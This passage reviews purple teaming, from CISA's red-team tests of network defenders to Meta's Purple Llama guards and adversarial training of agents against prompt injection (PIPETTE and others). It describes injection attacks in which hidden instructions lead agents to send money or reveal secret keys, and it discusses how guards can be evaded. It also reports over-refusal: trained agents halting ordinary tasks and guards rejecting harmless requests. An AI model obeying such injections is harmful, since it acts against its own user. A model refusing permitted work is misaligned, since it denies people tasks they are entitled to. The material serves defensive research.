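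CISA reports that the agency made reviewing alerts part of its analysts' daily work, after which they noticed new attempts to move between machines. The agency also repaired firewalls that had been misconfigured or accidentally switched off. It removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people, and has changed over 85% of the passwords on such accounts. It also rebuilt whole clusters of servers and introduced checks for servers that contact the internet unexpectedly.

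Some of these repairs, such as removing old accounts and rebuilding servers, could have followed from an ordinary written report. The daily reviews and better detection rules are easier to credit to the joint sessions. CISA also credits the sessions with "measurable improvements in response times", but it published no times. The case covers a single agency, and CISA had no similar agency that received only a report for comparison. CISA ran the sessions and wrote the account in coordination with the agency, so both had an interest in showing progress, though much of the account is unflattering to the agency. Above all, CISA reports no second secret test, which would have shown whether the defenders now noticed an intruder sooner.

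### Rules that fit one attacker

SILENTSHIELD's most useful lesson is that detection rules can be fitted too closely to a known attack. The agency's defenders found one of the red team's tools and wrote rules to recognise it. The rules uncovered several similar files, but the red team was also using six other command frameworks (software for controlling compromised machines), and the rules caught none of them.

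This would have counted as a success in a purple exercise that retested only the discovered tool, even though the attackers still had six other ways to control the network.

CISA's explanation points to a risk for any standing purple team. The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams with particular methods, and an attacker with different methods avoided nearly all of their detections. Regular practice against the same red team can teach a blue team to recognise that team's methods in particular. Weekly sessions may make this worse, because the blue team keeps seeing the red team's favourite tools. DORA offers some protection by requiring banks to hire an outside red team for at least every third test.

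The red team could also read the agency's detection rules and the exceptions to them on machines it had taken over. Some of the exceptions were far too broad. An intruder who could read the manufacturer's exception for its inventory software would find it just as helpful.

CISA advises defenders to write rules that detect behaviour attackers can hardly avoid. Whatever their tools, nearly all attackers run commands, set up a channel to the outside, secure their access, seek greater privileges and use stolen credentials. Feffer calls this quality robustness. But administrators also run commands and use powerful accounts all day, so defenders need to know what normal work looks like. The tested agency had no proper record of approved software and no standard set of tools for its administrators, which made an intruder's activity hard to tell from theirs. CISA therefore recommends recording the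 normal pattern of traffic, programs and logins and looking for departures from it. A joint exercise can show why this work is needed, but it does not replace the work.

Developers run a similar risk when they train a language model on jailbreaks that have already worked, because the model may learn to resist those examples and little else.

### Similar attacks on two organisations

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two more secret tests, which it had run at the same time and with similar methods on a government organisation and a water utility. Both had asked for a test. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* that the utility's analysts isolated three compromised computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government organisation never responded to the attack, which the red team confirmed by reading the security staff's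 email. The utility's times are informative because its analysts weren't expecting an attack.

The government organisation received alerts about the intrusion, but Starks reports that they were hidden among thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity ratings. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that staff reviewed some of the genuine alerts, couldn't work out who owned the system, and marked them as false. The organisation had several operations centres, which used different tools and couldn't see one another's alerts. Its analysts had no written procedure for escalating problems, so they waited when in doubt. A purple exercise that only added detection rules would have given them more alerts to ignore, when they needed fewer false alarms and clear authority to act.

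The utility only partly succeeded. After its analysts caught the first break-in, its IT contacts gave the red team access to a machine so that the test could continue, much like a leg-up in a European test. The red team then took full control of the network. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that the red team also reached every employee's email through the link between the utility's internal and cloud systems. The defenders caught the red team again when it tried to approach the systems that control the water equipment. If the test had stopped at the first detection, the utility would have had an excellent result but would not have learned that its email was exposed.

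WaterISAC, which shares security information within the water sector, attributes the utility's speed to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act fast, rather than to a bigger budget. That explanation is plausible and fits what went wrong at the agency in 2023, but the two organisations may have differed in many other ways, and comparing only two can't show which differences mattered. The comparison also doesn't test purple teaming. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, mentions a detailed report to each organisation after its test but no joint phase.

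### The missing comparison

These cases are better evidence for secret tests than for the joint work that follows them. The secret tests exposed failures that the organisations hadn't noticed, but the evidence for joint work on networks comes largely from SILENTSHIELD and practitioners' experience. Neither CISA nor the ECB compares organisations that held joint sessions with similar ones that received only a report. The ECB bases its guidance on many earlier tests but includes no results from them. A vendor's before-and-after coverage scores would not make up for the missing comparison, because the defenders have already seen the attacks by the second score and the vendor is selling the exercise.

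A single large organisation could run a fairer comparison. After a secret test, it could divide the missed procedures into two groups at random. The teams would hold joint sessions on one group, and the blue team would receive only a written report on the other. Some months later, a new red team would attack without warning, using variants of procedures from both groups. If the blue team noticed more of the variants of procedures covered in the joint sessions, the organisation could attribute the difference to those sessions. The result would probably understate their benefit, because the blue team might also use what it learned in them to detect the other variants. A bank would have to do this outside its compulsory DORA test, because the law requires the two teams to replay the attack together.

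## What Meta released under the name Purple Llama

Companies had been running purple exercises on their networks for nearly a decade when Meta applied the name to generative AI. Meta develops Llama, a family of open-weight language models, and on 7 December 2023 it launched Purple Llama, a set of free tools for people who build products on such models. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) explains the colour by saying that dealing with the problems of generative AI takes both "attack (red team) and defensive (blue team) postures". It describes purple teaming as a collaborative way to evaluate and reduce risks that combines the responsibilities of both teams. This resembles the meaning of the term in network security, although Meta leaves out the retest.

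The release consisted of a benchmark called CyberSecEval, a guard model called Llama Guard, and a Responsible Use Guide for developers. Developers could use the benchmark to look for weaknesses, as a red team does, and the guard model to block harmful content, which is closer to a blue team's work.

### The benchmark

In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) set out to measure the risk that a model writes insecure code for a well-meaning programmer and the risk that it complies when asked to help with a cyberattack.

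To test whether models write insecure code, the researchers searched open-source programs for lines that matched any of 189 rules describing risky habits. One such habit is using strcpy, a C function that can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The model receives either the ten lines before the risky one to continue or an instruction to write code that does the same job. The benchmark then applies the same rules to the model's code, and the score is the share of tests in which no rule matches.

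To test whether a model would help with cyberattacks, security professionals wrote sentence fragments, such as an opening ("As a security tester"), a request for code, and an attacker's technique. The researchers combined the fragments and had a language model reword them for variety, producing 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A program counts the tested model's obvious refusals, and other language models judge whether its remaining answers would help an attacker.

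Bhatt and colleagues ran the benchmark on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests and complied with 53% of the requests for help with attacks. Models that were better at coding did worse on both measures. The researchers suspected that models that learn more from their training code also learn more of its insecure practices. All seven models are now at least three years old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

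The researchers also checked samples of the results by hand. Of the code that their rules flagged, 96% was insecure, but the rules caught only 79% of the insecure code. For help with attacks, the figures were 94% and 84%. In both tests, the bad answers that were missed outnumbered the good answers that were wrongly flagged, so the true rates were probably higher than published. If the errors in the samples were typical of the whole benchmark, the models wrote insecure code about 36% of the time and helped with about 59% of the attacks.

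Each test consists of one prompt in English, and CyberSecEval never rewords a request that the model refuses.

### The guard model and the guide

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a small Llama 2 model trained to flag unsafe content in conversations. Its input is a conversation, a list of forbidden kinds of content, and an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the main model's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that apply. A deployer can run it on a prompt before the main model responds, and again on the response before the user sees it. The six original categories were violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm.

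The researchers built the training data from prompts that Anthropic, another AI developer, had published. They had a Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled each prompt and answer. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs for training and the rest for testing.

Meta's researchers scored Llama Guard on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards a classifier for catching harmful text without flagging harmless text. On Meta's own test prompts it scored 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool. But Llama Guard had an advantage, because it had trained on examples from the same collection, labelled by the same people under the same definitions. On OpenAI's test data, OpenAI's tool was slightly ahead, 0.856 to 0.847. A fairer comparison used ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that neither tool had trained on,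 where Llama Guard led 0.626 to 0.588. Some categories in Meta's collection also had very few examples. Only 89 prompts concerned suicide or self-harm, so the test set would have contained about 22 of them.

The Responsible Use Guide is advice for developers that Meta had already written for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. The guide recommends that developers check all of a model's inputs and outputs, and Meta offered Llama Guard as a way to do so.

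### A test and a filter for different risks

Suppose a company had built a coding assistant on Llama 2 in January 2024 and used both of Meta's tools. CyberSecEval might have shown that the assistant wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests. Adding Llama Guard probably would not have lowered that figure, because none of its six categories covers insecure code. Llama Guard might have blocked some requests for help with cyberattacks as criminal planning, but Meta's examples of criminal planning were arson, kidnapping and theft. Neither paper measured how many such requests it would block.

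The December 2023 release doesn't meet the working definition of purple teaming. Meta published one tool of each kind, but the benchmark's findings did not change the guard, and neither paper reports a retest with the guard in place. There is also no sign that the two groups worked together as red and blue teams do. The papers share no authors, although Inan and colleagues thank one of the benchmark's authors as a technical partner.

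Red teamers helped build Llama Guard, mainly by labelling data. Inan and colleagues point out that this work was separate from Meta's red-teaming of its production models. Outside contractors also red-teamed the guard, because anyone can use it as an ordinary chatbot instead of a classifier. They found no risks beyond those of the Llama 2 model it came from. A deployer would care more about whether an attacker can get harmful text past the guard.

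In Meta's defence, it was supplying tools for others to use. Bhatt and colleagues expected developers to run the benchmark repeatedly as they improved their models, a form of retesting. A developer could do this with the benchmark alone, by training a model to write safer code and then measuring it again. The guard added little to that cycle because it addressed other risks.

The day after the launch, Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, raised a different objection. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison (2023) complained that the release mentioned prompt injection only once, in the 27-page guide, and wrongly described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", which is a description of jailbreaking. The difference matters because a filter for forbidden content may not flag a hidden instruction to forward someone's email, since the instruction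 contains no hate speech or mention of weapons.

Willison thought that neither of the benchmark's two risks was nearly as important as prompt injection, and guessed that Meta had said little about it because nobody knew how to fix it. The criticism of the guide's definition holds whichever risk matters most. In a version of the Llama Guard paper dated 13 December, Inan and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may itself be vulnerable to prompt injection, but they report no test of this.

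### Findings that changed the guards

Meta began to close these gaps in April 2024, when *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) added tests for prompt injection. Each test gives the model a developer's instructions, then an input containing an attack, and another model judges whether the attack worked. In one test, the developer's instructions contain a secret key, and the input tells the model to forget its instructions and reveal the key. In others, the attack is hidden in a document such as a job applicant's CV. Meta counts both kinds as prompt injection, although only the hidden kind makes a model act against its own user. Between 26% and 41% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

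CyberSecEval 2 also tested abuse of code interpreters, which let a model run the programs it writes. A test prompt might ask the model to write and run a program that wipes the hard drive of the machine it is using. The models complied with 13% to 47% of such requests.

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on these tests but be useless, so the researchers added the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for harmful ones. They measured it with legitimate questions about computer security that sound suspicious.

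*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024) applied the benchmark to Meta's new Llama 3 models and reported how well a set of guards dealt with the weaknesses.

| Weakness | Meta's guard | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Code Shield | No before-and-after score |
| Help with cyberattacks | Llama Guard 3 | Harmful answers fell by 50–54% |
| Abuse of a code interpreter | Llama Guard 3, with a new category | Harmful answers fell to 0 |
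| Prompt injection | Prompt Guard | The guard detected 71.4% of hidden attacks |

The code interpreter is the clearest case of a loop between testing and defence. After measuring the weakness in April, Meta's researchers added "Code Interpreter Abuse" to Llama Guard's categories, trained the guard on examples of it, and reran the test prompts with the guard in place. *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's software documentation, still lists the category as the last of the guard's 14.

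The fall to 0 was a small improvement, because the largest Llama 3 model had complied with only about 1% of the prompts without the guard. The retest also used the same kind of direct request, one prompt at a time and with no jailbreaks. Meta did not retest the guard with disguised requests, which would have been the equivalent of trying a renamed copy of whoami. Wan and colleagues expected real attackers to find prompts that got past both the guard and the model, so they told deployers to rely mainly on monitoring and on isolating the machine that runs the code.

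When the guard checked both prompts and answers, harmful answers to requests for help with cyberattacks fell by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and 53.9% for the next largest. But the guard also refused 10% of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with 2% when it checked only the answers.

Prompt Guard was Meta's first guard built to detect prompt injection. It labels text as a jailbreak, an injection or harmless. In a test on real jailbreaks kept out of its training, it caught 97.5% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts. The researchers also tested it on texts from CyberSecEval that contained hidden injections, and on harmless copies with the injections removed. It caught 71.4% of the injections and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless copies.

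The base-rate problem applies here too. If an assistant reads 10,000 documents and ten contain an injection, Prompt Guard would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 100 other documents. The test measured only whether Prompt Guard detected an attack, not whether a missed attack would have succeeded against the model.

The benchmark isn't a fair way to retest Code Shield, the filter for insecure code, because Meta built the filter from the same rules that score the benchmark. Those rules would find few faults in code they had already screened. The hand-checked samples from 2023 are a better guide, and the rules missed about a fifth of the insecure code in them.

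Meta had therefore done more than publish one tool of each kind. It had changed a guard in response to findings, and the researchers had measured the change. But Meta had made both the guards that Wan and colleagues tested and the attacks they used. They describe no session in which an attacker watched a guard work and adapted to it.

### From defending models to using them

Later versions of the benchmark also measured how models could help attackers and defenders of other systems. For CyberSecEval 3, Meta had 62 employees, half of them security experts, try to break into practice machines, first with only a search engine and then with Llama 3 as well. The model made no statistically significant difference. In a separate test, Llama 3 tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on its own, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. These results are from mid-2024 and don't show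 what current models can do, because current models are far more capable.

According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*, CyberSecEval 4 followed in April 2025 with two tests of defensive skill. CyberSOC Eval measures how useful AI systems are in security operations centres, and AutoPatchBench measures how well they repair software flaws automatically. A blue team could use both to choose an AI assistant. The tests evaluate AI as a security tool, not whether attackers can turn it against its user.

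*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that ask models for malicious code, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running cybersecurity benchmark suite for language models. It notes that each release it covers adds tests and keeps the old ones. Keeping the old tests allows comparisons over time, but fixed tests can become less reliable if models are trained on them, and the risk is greater here because anyone can download the prompts. Bhatt and colleagues warned in 2023 that models might already have seen some of the open-source code behind the benchmark.

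### Testing attacks and usefulness together

LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in April 2025, is the tool that best fits the project's name. It protects agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks such as reading email, browsing the web or running commands. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents because they read material from strangers and can act on it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as a last layer of defence and says that Meta uses it in its own products. Nine of the thirteen people who wrote the CyberSecEval 3 paper also worked on LlamaFirewall, so its builders included people with experience of designing attacks.

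LlamaFirewall combines Code Shield with two checks for attacks on the agent. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how they work. Prompt Guard 2 is a small, fast classifier that scans text from users and tools for signs of an attack. AlignmentCheck uses a much larger model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for, and stops the agent if they diverge. This second check can catch an injection even when its wording looks harmless. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts sending out passwords, AlignmentCheck can detect the attack from the change in the agent's goal.

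Meta's researchers tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with planted attacks. Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, reports that the combined system cut the attack success rate by about 90%, from 17.6% to 1.75%. The share of tasks that the agents completed also fell by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

Each check also helped on its own. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives an attack success rate of 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 alone, with almost no drop in completed tasks. Vaughan puts the rate with AlignmentCheck alone at 2.9%. If the two checks had failed independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.2%. The measured rate was somewhat higher, which suggests that some attacks tend to defeat both. Most of the benefit came from AlignmentCheck, which is slower and more expensive, and which Chennabasappa and colleagues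 still called experimental.

This test corrects several faults of the 2023 release. It runs both the attack and the defence on the same agent, compares the results with and without the guard, and measures how much the guard reduces the agent's useful work. It also covers prompt injection, the risk that Willison had accused Meta of neglecting.

Testing LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo still isn't a purple team exercise, because the attacks come from a fixed collection. AgentDojo can show that LlamaFirewall stops those attacks, but not how long someone who could study the guard would need to get around it. The detection rules at the US agency that CISA tested had failed in this way.

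There are also doubts about AgentDojo itself. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed a simple filter between agents and their tools and achieved the lowest possible attack success rates on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. But they also found that such benchmarks had flawed measures of success, programming bugs and weak attacks. LlamaFirewall's 1.75% is therefore good evidence that it stops simple, known attacks, but tells us little about how well it would stop a determined attacker.

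### Purple Llama in late 2026

Meta has dropped the purple name from its branding but kept it for the code repository. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mastering Llama Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide last checked in June, says the tools are now called Llama Protections. Developers still use them. Vaughan's article, also from June, explains how to connect LlamaFirewall to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

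It is harder to establish whether Meta is still developing the tools. The menu on its documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* includes the company's newer Muse models, so Meta has updated the site in 2026. However, the guards offered there, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, both date from April 2025. Meta and its research partners added a paper on CyberSOCEval, the test for security operations centres, in September 2025. The public records of changes to the code are too old to show whether work continues. SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama* lists a change within the previous week, but the page is undated and appears to come from 2025.

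As of late 2026, the tools are available and documented, but there is no sign that Meta has released a new guard in more than a year and a half. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on known attacks, and attackers have had that time to invent others. Meta recommends training the guard further on examples from the deployer's own application. Deployers who do this can keep the guard up to date without Meta's help if they have someone to find the new attacks.

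## Training a model on the attacks found against it

Meta advises continuing to train Prompt Guard 2, a filter that runs beside the main model, on new attacks. Developers can also train the main model this way. An attacker, usually another language model, searches for prompts that get past the target's defences. The developer trains the target on the prompts that worked, a method called adversarial training, and then tests it with attacks it was not trained on. This is the closest technical counterpart to the attack, fix and retest of a purple team exercise. The test needs new attacks because a model may learn to resist little beyond its training examples. The US agency's new detection rules were similarly narrow, catching one of the red team's tools and missing six others.

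### From human testers to automatic attackers

At first, people did the attacking. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, attacked successive versions of Meta's model over several months. After each round, Meta used their conversations to train the next version, which testers then attacked. Meta measured how many prompts per person per hour drew a forbidden answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45, or from about one prompt every half hour to fewer than one every two hours. The rate also depends on the attackers, so some of the fall may have come from testers running out of ideas.

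Human testing is slow and expensive, and Meta soon tried automating both attack and defense. *MART* (Ge, Zhou et al., 2023) started with about 2,400 handwritten prompts and two copies of one model, an attacker and a target. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the prompts that had worked in the previous round, and the target answered them. Two other models scored the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target on its own answers that had scored well on both.

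After four rounds, unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7% according to the safety scorer, but by 53.7% according to human judges. The scorer had also selected the training examples, so the target model had probably learned, in part, to give answers the scorer would rate as safe.

An attacker that only varies its past successes can miss other weaknesses. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewarded a very small attacker model for novelty. It found 196 prompts that drew toxic text from a Llama 2 chat model. In Meta's published results on a fixed set of prompts, that chat model had produced no toxic text. Rainbow Teaming, another 2024 method, was also designed to generate diverse attacks.

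### PIPETTE's training set and reward

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as purple teaming, a term that a 2024 paper it cites had already applied to training language models. The method protects agents against prompt injection, which is harder to train for than jailbreaks. A model can refuse a user who attempts a jailbreak, but an agent that reads an email with a malicious instruction hidden in it has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the email to do what its user asked.

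Each case pairs a user's task with an injected task, such as sending money to the attacker. An attacker model writes the injection, and the researchers' software plants it in the material the agent reads. A program then checks which of the two tasks the agent carried out. The training set contains every combination of user's task, injected task and injection for which the agent carried out the injected task, whether or not it also finished the user's task.

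The agent then practises on these cases and receives a defence reward of U × (1 − A).

| What the agent did | U | A | Defence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the user's task and ignored the injection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finished both tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carried out only the injected task | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stopped without finishing either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can't earn this reward by refusing everything. But it gets zero both for being too cautious and for obeying the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

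Training with such a reward is called reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to copy recorded examples. For this method, the researchers record what the agent did when its material contained no injection, and train it to do the same when one is present.

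### A stronger attacker and a weaker defence

He et al. tested whether an attacker whose attacks succeed on more tasks supplies better training data. They used two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Each attacked 560 training pairs taken from AgentDyn, a set of agent tasks.

PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39%, even though it made twice as many attempts. PISmith also produced the larger training set, with 7,132 successful injections compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set. They did the same with Llama-8B, a Llama 3.1 model, and tried both training methods.

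The retest used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed collection of injections. The other two, TAP and Genetic, are search programs in which one language model keeps rewriting an injection while another scores how close each attempt came to succeeding, for up to about 250 attempts per pair. Worst-case attack success is the highest of the three attacks' success rates.

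| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Change in tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 8 more |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 1 more |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) | 2 more |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 1 fewer |

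PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. Even that gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two groups of 40 are treated as independent samples. The Llama-8B rows also provide little evidence about stronger attackers, because the two attackers were nearly tied on that model's training pairs, with PISmith breaking 27.32% and RL-Hammer 25.18%.

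Results can also vary when researchers repeat the same training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model against jailbreaks three times with the same recipe. On one benchmark, attack success averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between runs. Without the attacker's initial training, the standard deviation was 16.9 points. The 20-point gap in He and colleagues' study is based on a single result for each combination, so nobody knows how much of it would remain in a second run.

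The paper draws the suitably modest conclusion that a higher success rate in red-teaming doesn't guarantee a more robust model after training. One clear counterexample is nearly enough to support that. The data don't show that attacks from stronger attackers are usually worse for training.

### Many attacks, few strategies

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's additional successes came from using the same few strategies on more tasks. An attacker rewarded for each success gets no extra reward for finding a second strategy once the first one works. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) reports that without a reward for diversity, the attacker tends to settle on a single pattern and trains the defender poorly.

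Both RL-Hammer and PISmith have features meant to prevent such repetition, but they measure wording. RL-Hammer reports that its attacker could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of reworded injections may therefore teach the defender to resist only one strategy.

PIPETTE tries to reward new strategies instead. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers, so that explanations with similar meanings have similar vectors. An algorithm then looks for a "strategy dictionary" of 32 basic strategies that can be combined, a few at a time, to reproduce all the explanations.

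When a new injection succeeds, the software picks the known strategies in the dictionary that match it best. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the injection, and the software converts the rating to a score E between 0 and 1. The reward for a new strategy is A × (1 − E), where A is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a failed injection earns nothing even if it is original. A successful injection rated 4 has E = 0.75 and earns 0.25, while one that the known strategies don't explain at all earns 1. The attacker also keeps its ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight.

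The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries. A new strategy therefore soon stops benefiting the attacker, even if the attacker returns to it later.

Before PIPETTE, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) had already applied this idea, using a rolling dictionary of strategies to reward an attacker for diversity.

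To check for repetition, He and colleagues measured how well the strategies each attacker had found could explain the ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after an early peak. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60. On Llama-8B it reached 0.77, while RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.35. These scores fit the researchers' explanation, but they cover only one family of attacks and come from a language model whose ratings nobody has compared with human judgement.

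In the retest, training on PIPETTE's attacks also produced the lowest worst-case attack success for each model and training method. On Qwen3-4B, the rate fell to 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised fine-tuning. On Llama-8B, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%.

The new reward may not account for all of the improvement. PIPETTE's attacker worked on twelve task pairs per step and the other two on four, so over 250 steps it made 3,000 draws from the training pairs, against 1,000 for each of the others. Its training set could be more varied for that reason alone. He et al. acknowledge that the attackers differed in sampling and in the size of their training sets. Running PIPETTE's attacker without the strategy reward would have separated the two explanations, but their ablation, a test that removes parts of a method one by one, covers only the defender's training.

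### The price in usefulness

Adversarial training can make an agent worse at its ordinary tasks. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 60 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks when no attack was present. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed 48. It completed 53 after reinforcement learning on the same attacks, and 59 after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks. Llama-8B's total fell further, from 39 tasks to as few as 15.

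These losses complicate the retest results, since an agent can be hard to hijack partly because it gets less done. Supervised fine-tuning produced lower attack success than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it usually left the agent less useful. He and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned agents learn to refuse or stop whenever a document contains something that sounds like a command.

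PIPETTE adds two elements to the defender's training to limit the damage. The first teaches the agent to write out two checks in its reasoning before it acts. It checks whether the material it has just read contains any instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's task. The second check has much the same purpose as AlignmentCheck in Meta's LlamaFirewall, but the agent does it itself and needs no second model once in use.

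The second element is a separate reward for each token, a word or part of a word, in the agent's output. During training, the researchers know where the injection is, so they can calculate how likely the agent would have been to write each token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore it earn a higher reward. These rewards show which parts of the output were good or bad, which gives the agent more guidance than a single zero for the whole attempt.

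He and colleagues added these elements one at a time to Qwen3-4B, using PIPETTE's attacks for training and ChatInject for the test.

| Training | Attack success | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Defence reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and token rewards | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

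The simple defence reward accounts for nearly all the fall in attack success. The two checks mainly help the agent finish its user's task despite an attack. The token rewards appear to help with ordinary work, but the gain is only from 59 to 63 tasks out of 97 and could be partly luck. Because ChatInject is a fixed collection of attacks, the comparison doesn't show how much either element helps against an attacker that keeps searching for new ones.

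Filters make an agent less useful in a different way. He et al. also put Meta's Prompt Guard in front of an untrained Qwen3-4B and ran five fixed attacks. Average attack success fell from 33.29% to 10.29%, but the share of user tasks the agent finished under attack also fell, from 44.48% to 25.52%. When the filter flags a document, it discards the whole thing, including whatever the user needed from it. With PIPETTE's training and no filter, attack success was 0.48% and the agent finished 57.86% of the tasks.

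### PIPETTE against attackers that search

The hardest test ran the complete method against TAP and Genetic on the 40 AgentDojo pairs. The researchers compared it with two earlier methods of training against prompt injection, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, each on a model for which the method's developers had released a trained version. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, comes trained to give some sources of instructions priority over others.

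| Model | Defence | Attack success, TAP | Attack success, Genetic | User's task finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.21% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.90% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.78% |
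| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own training | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE added | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.48% |

PIPETTE had the lowest attack success on every model, with little or no loss of performance on ordinary work. The drop on GPT-OSS-20B under Genetic, from 37 broken tasks to four, is far too large to be chance. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, PIPETTE lowered the share of user tasks finished under attack, from 97.5% to 87.5% with TAP and to 90.0% with Genetic.

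A fixed test can miss a large difference between defenses. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the average attack success rate against SecOPD was 0.52%, about the same as the 0.48% against PIPETTE on that model. Only the searching attackers revealed a difference. Under Genetic, the rate against SecOPD was 30%, six times the rate against PIPETTE. The 40 pairs were harder than average, because a fixed attack had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B on each of them, but both methods faced the same 40.

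That choice of pairs also means the percentages measure performance on difficult cases, not how often attacks would succeed in general. A result of 0 out of 40 does not prove that the agent is immune, because if attacks succeeded on 7% of such tasks, a sample of 40 would still contain no successes about one time in 18.

A real attacker could also try harder than the attacking model, which had only about 4 billion parameters and stopped after some 250 attempts. The researchers assume that an attacker knows how the defence works, but they gave the search programs no instructions about PIPETTE's two checks. An attacker who knew about the checks could design injections to satisfy them, just as CISA's red team could read the agency's detection rules and look for the exceptions. The training and test tasks also shared some tools, such as email and banking, and some injected tasks had similar goals.

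PIPETTE runs the loop once. The attacker works against the original model, the defender trains on the results, and a retest produces a score. PIPETTE doesn't then train the model on the attacks that succeeded in the retest, though in a network exercise the equivalent step would come next. He et al. say their attacker might succeed too rarely against the hardened model to learn from its successes. They also acknowledge that a single pass can't find weaknesses that appear only after training.

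### Training attacker and defender together

Other researchers train the attacker and defender together, so the attacker always faces the defender's latest version. The methods below deal with jailbreaks, so their success rates aren't comparable with PIPETTE's.

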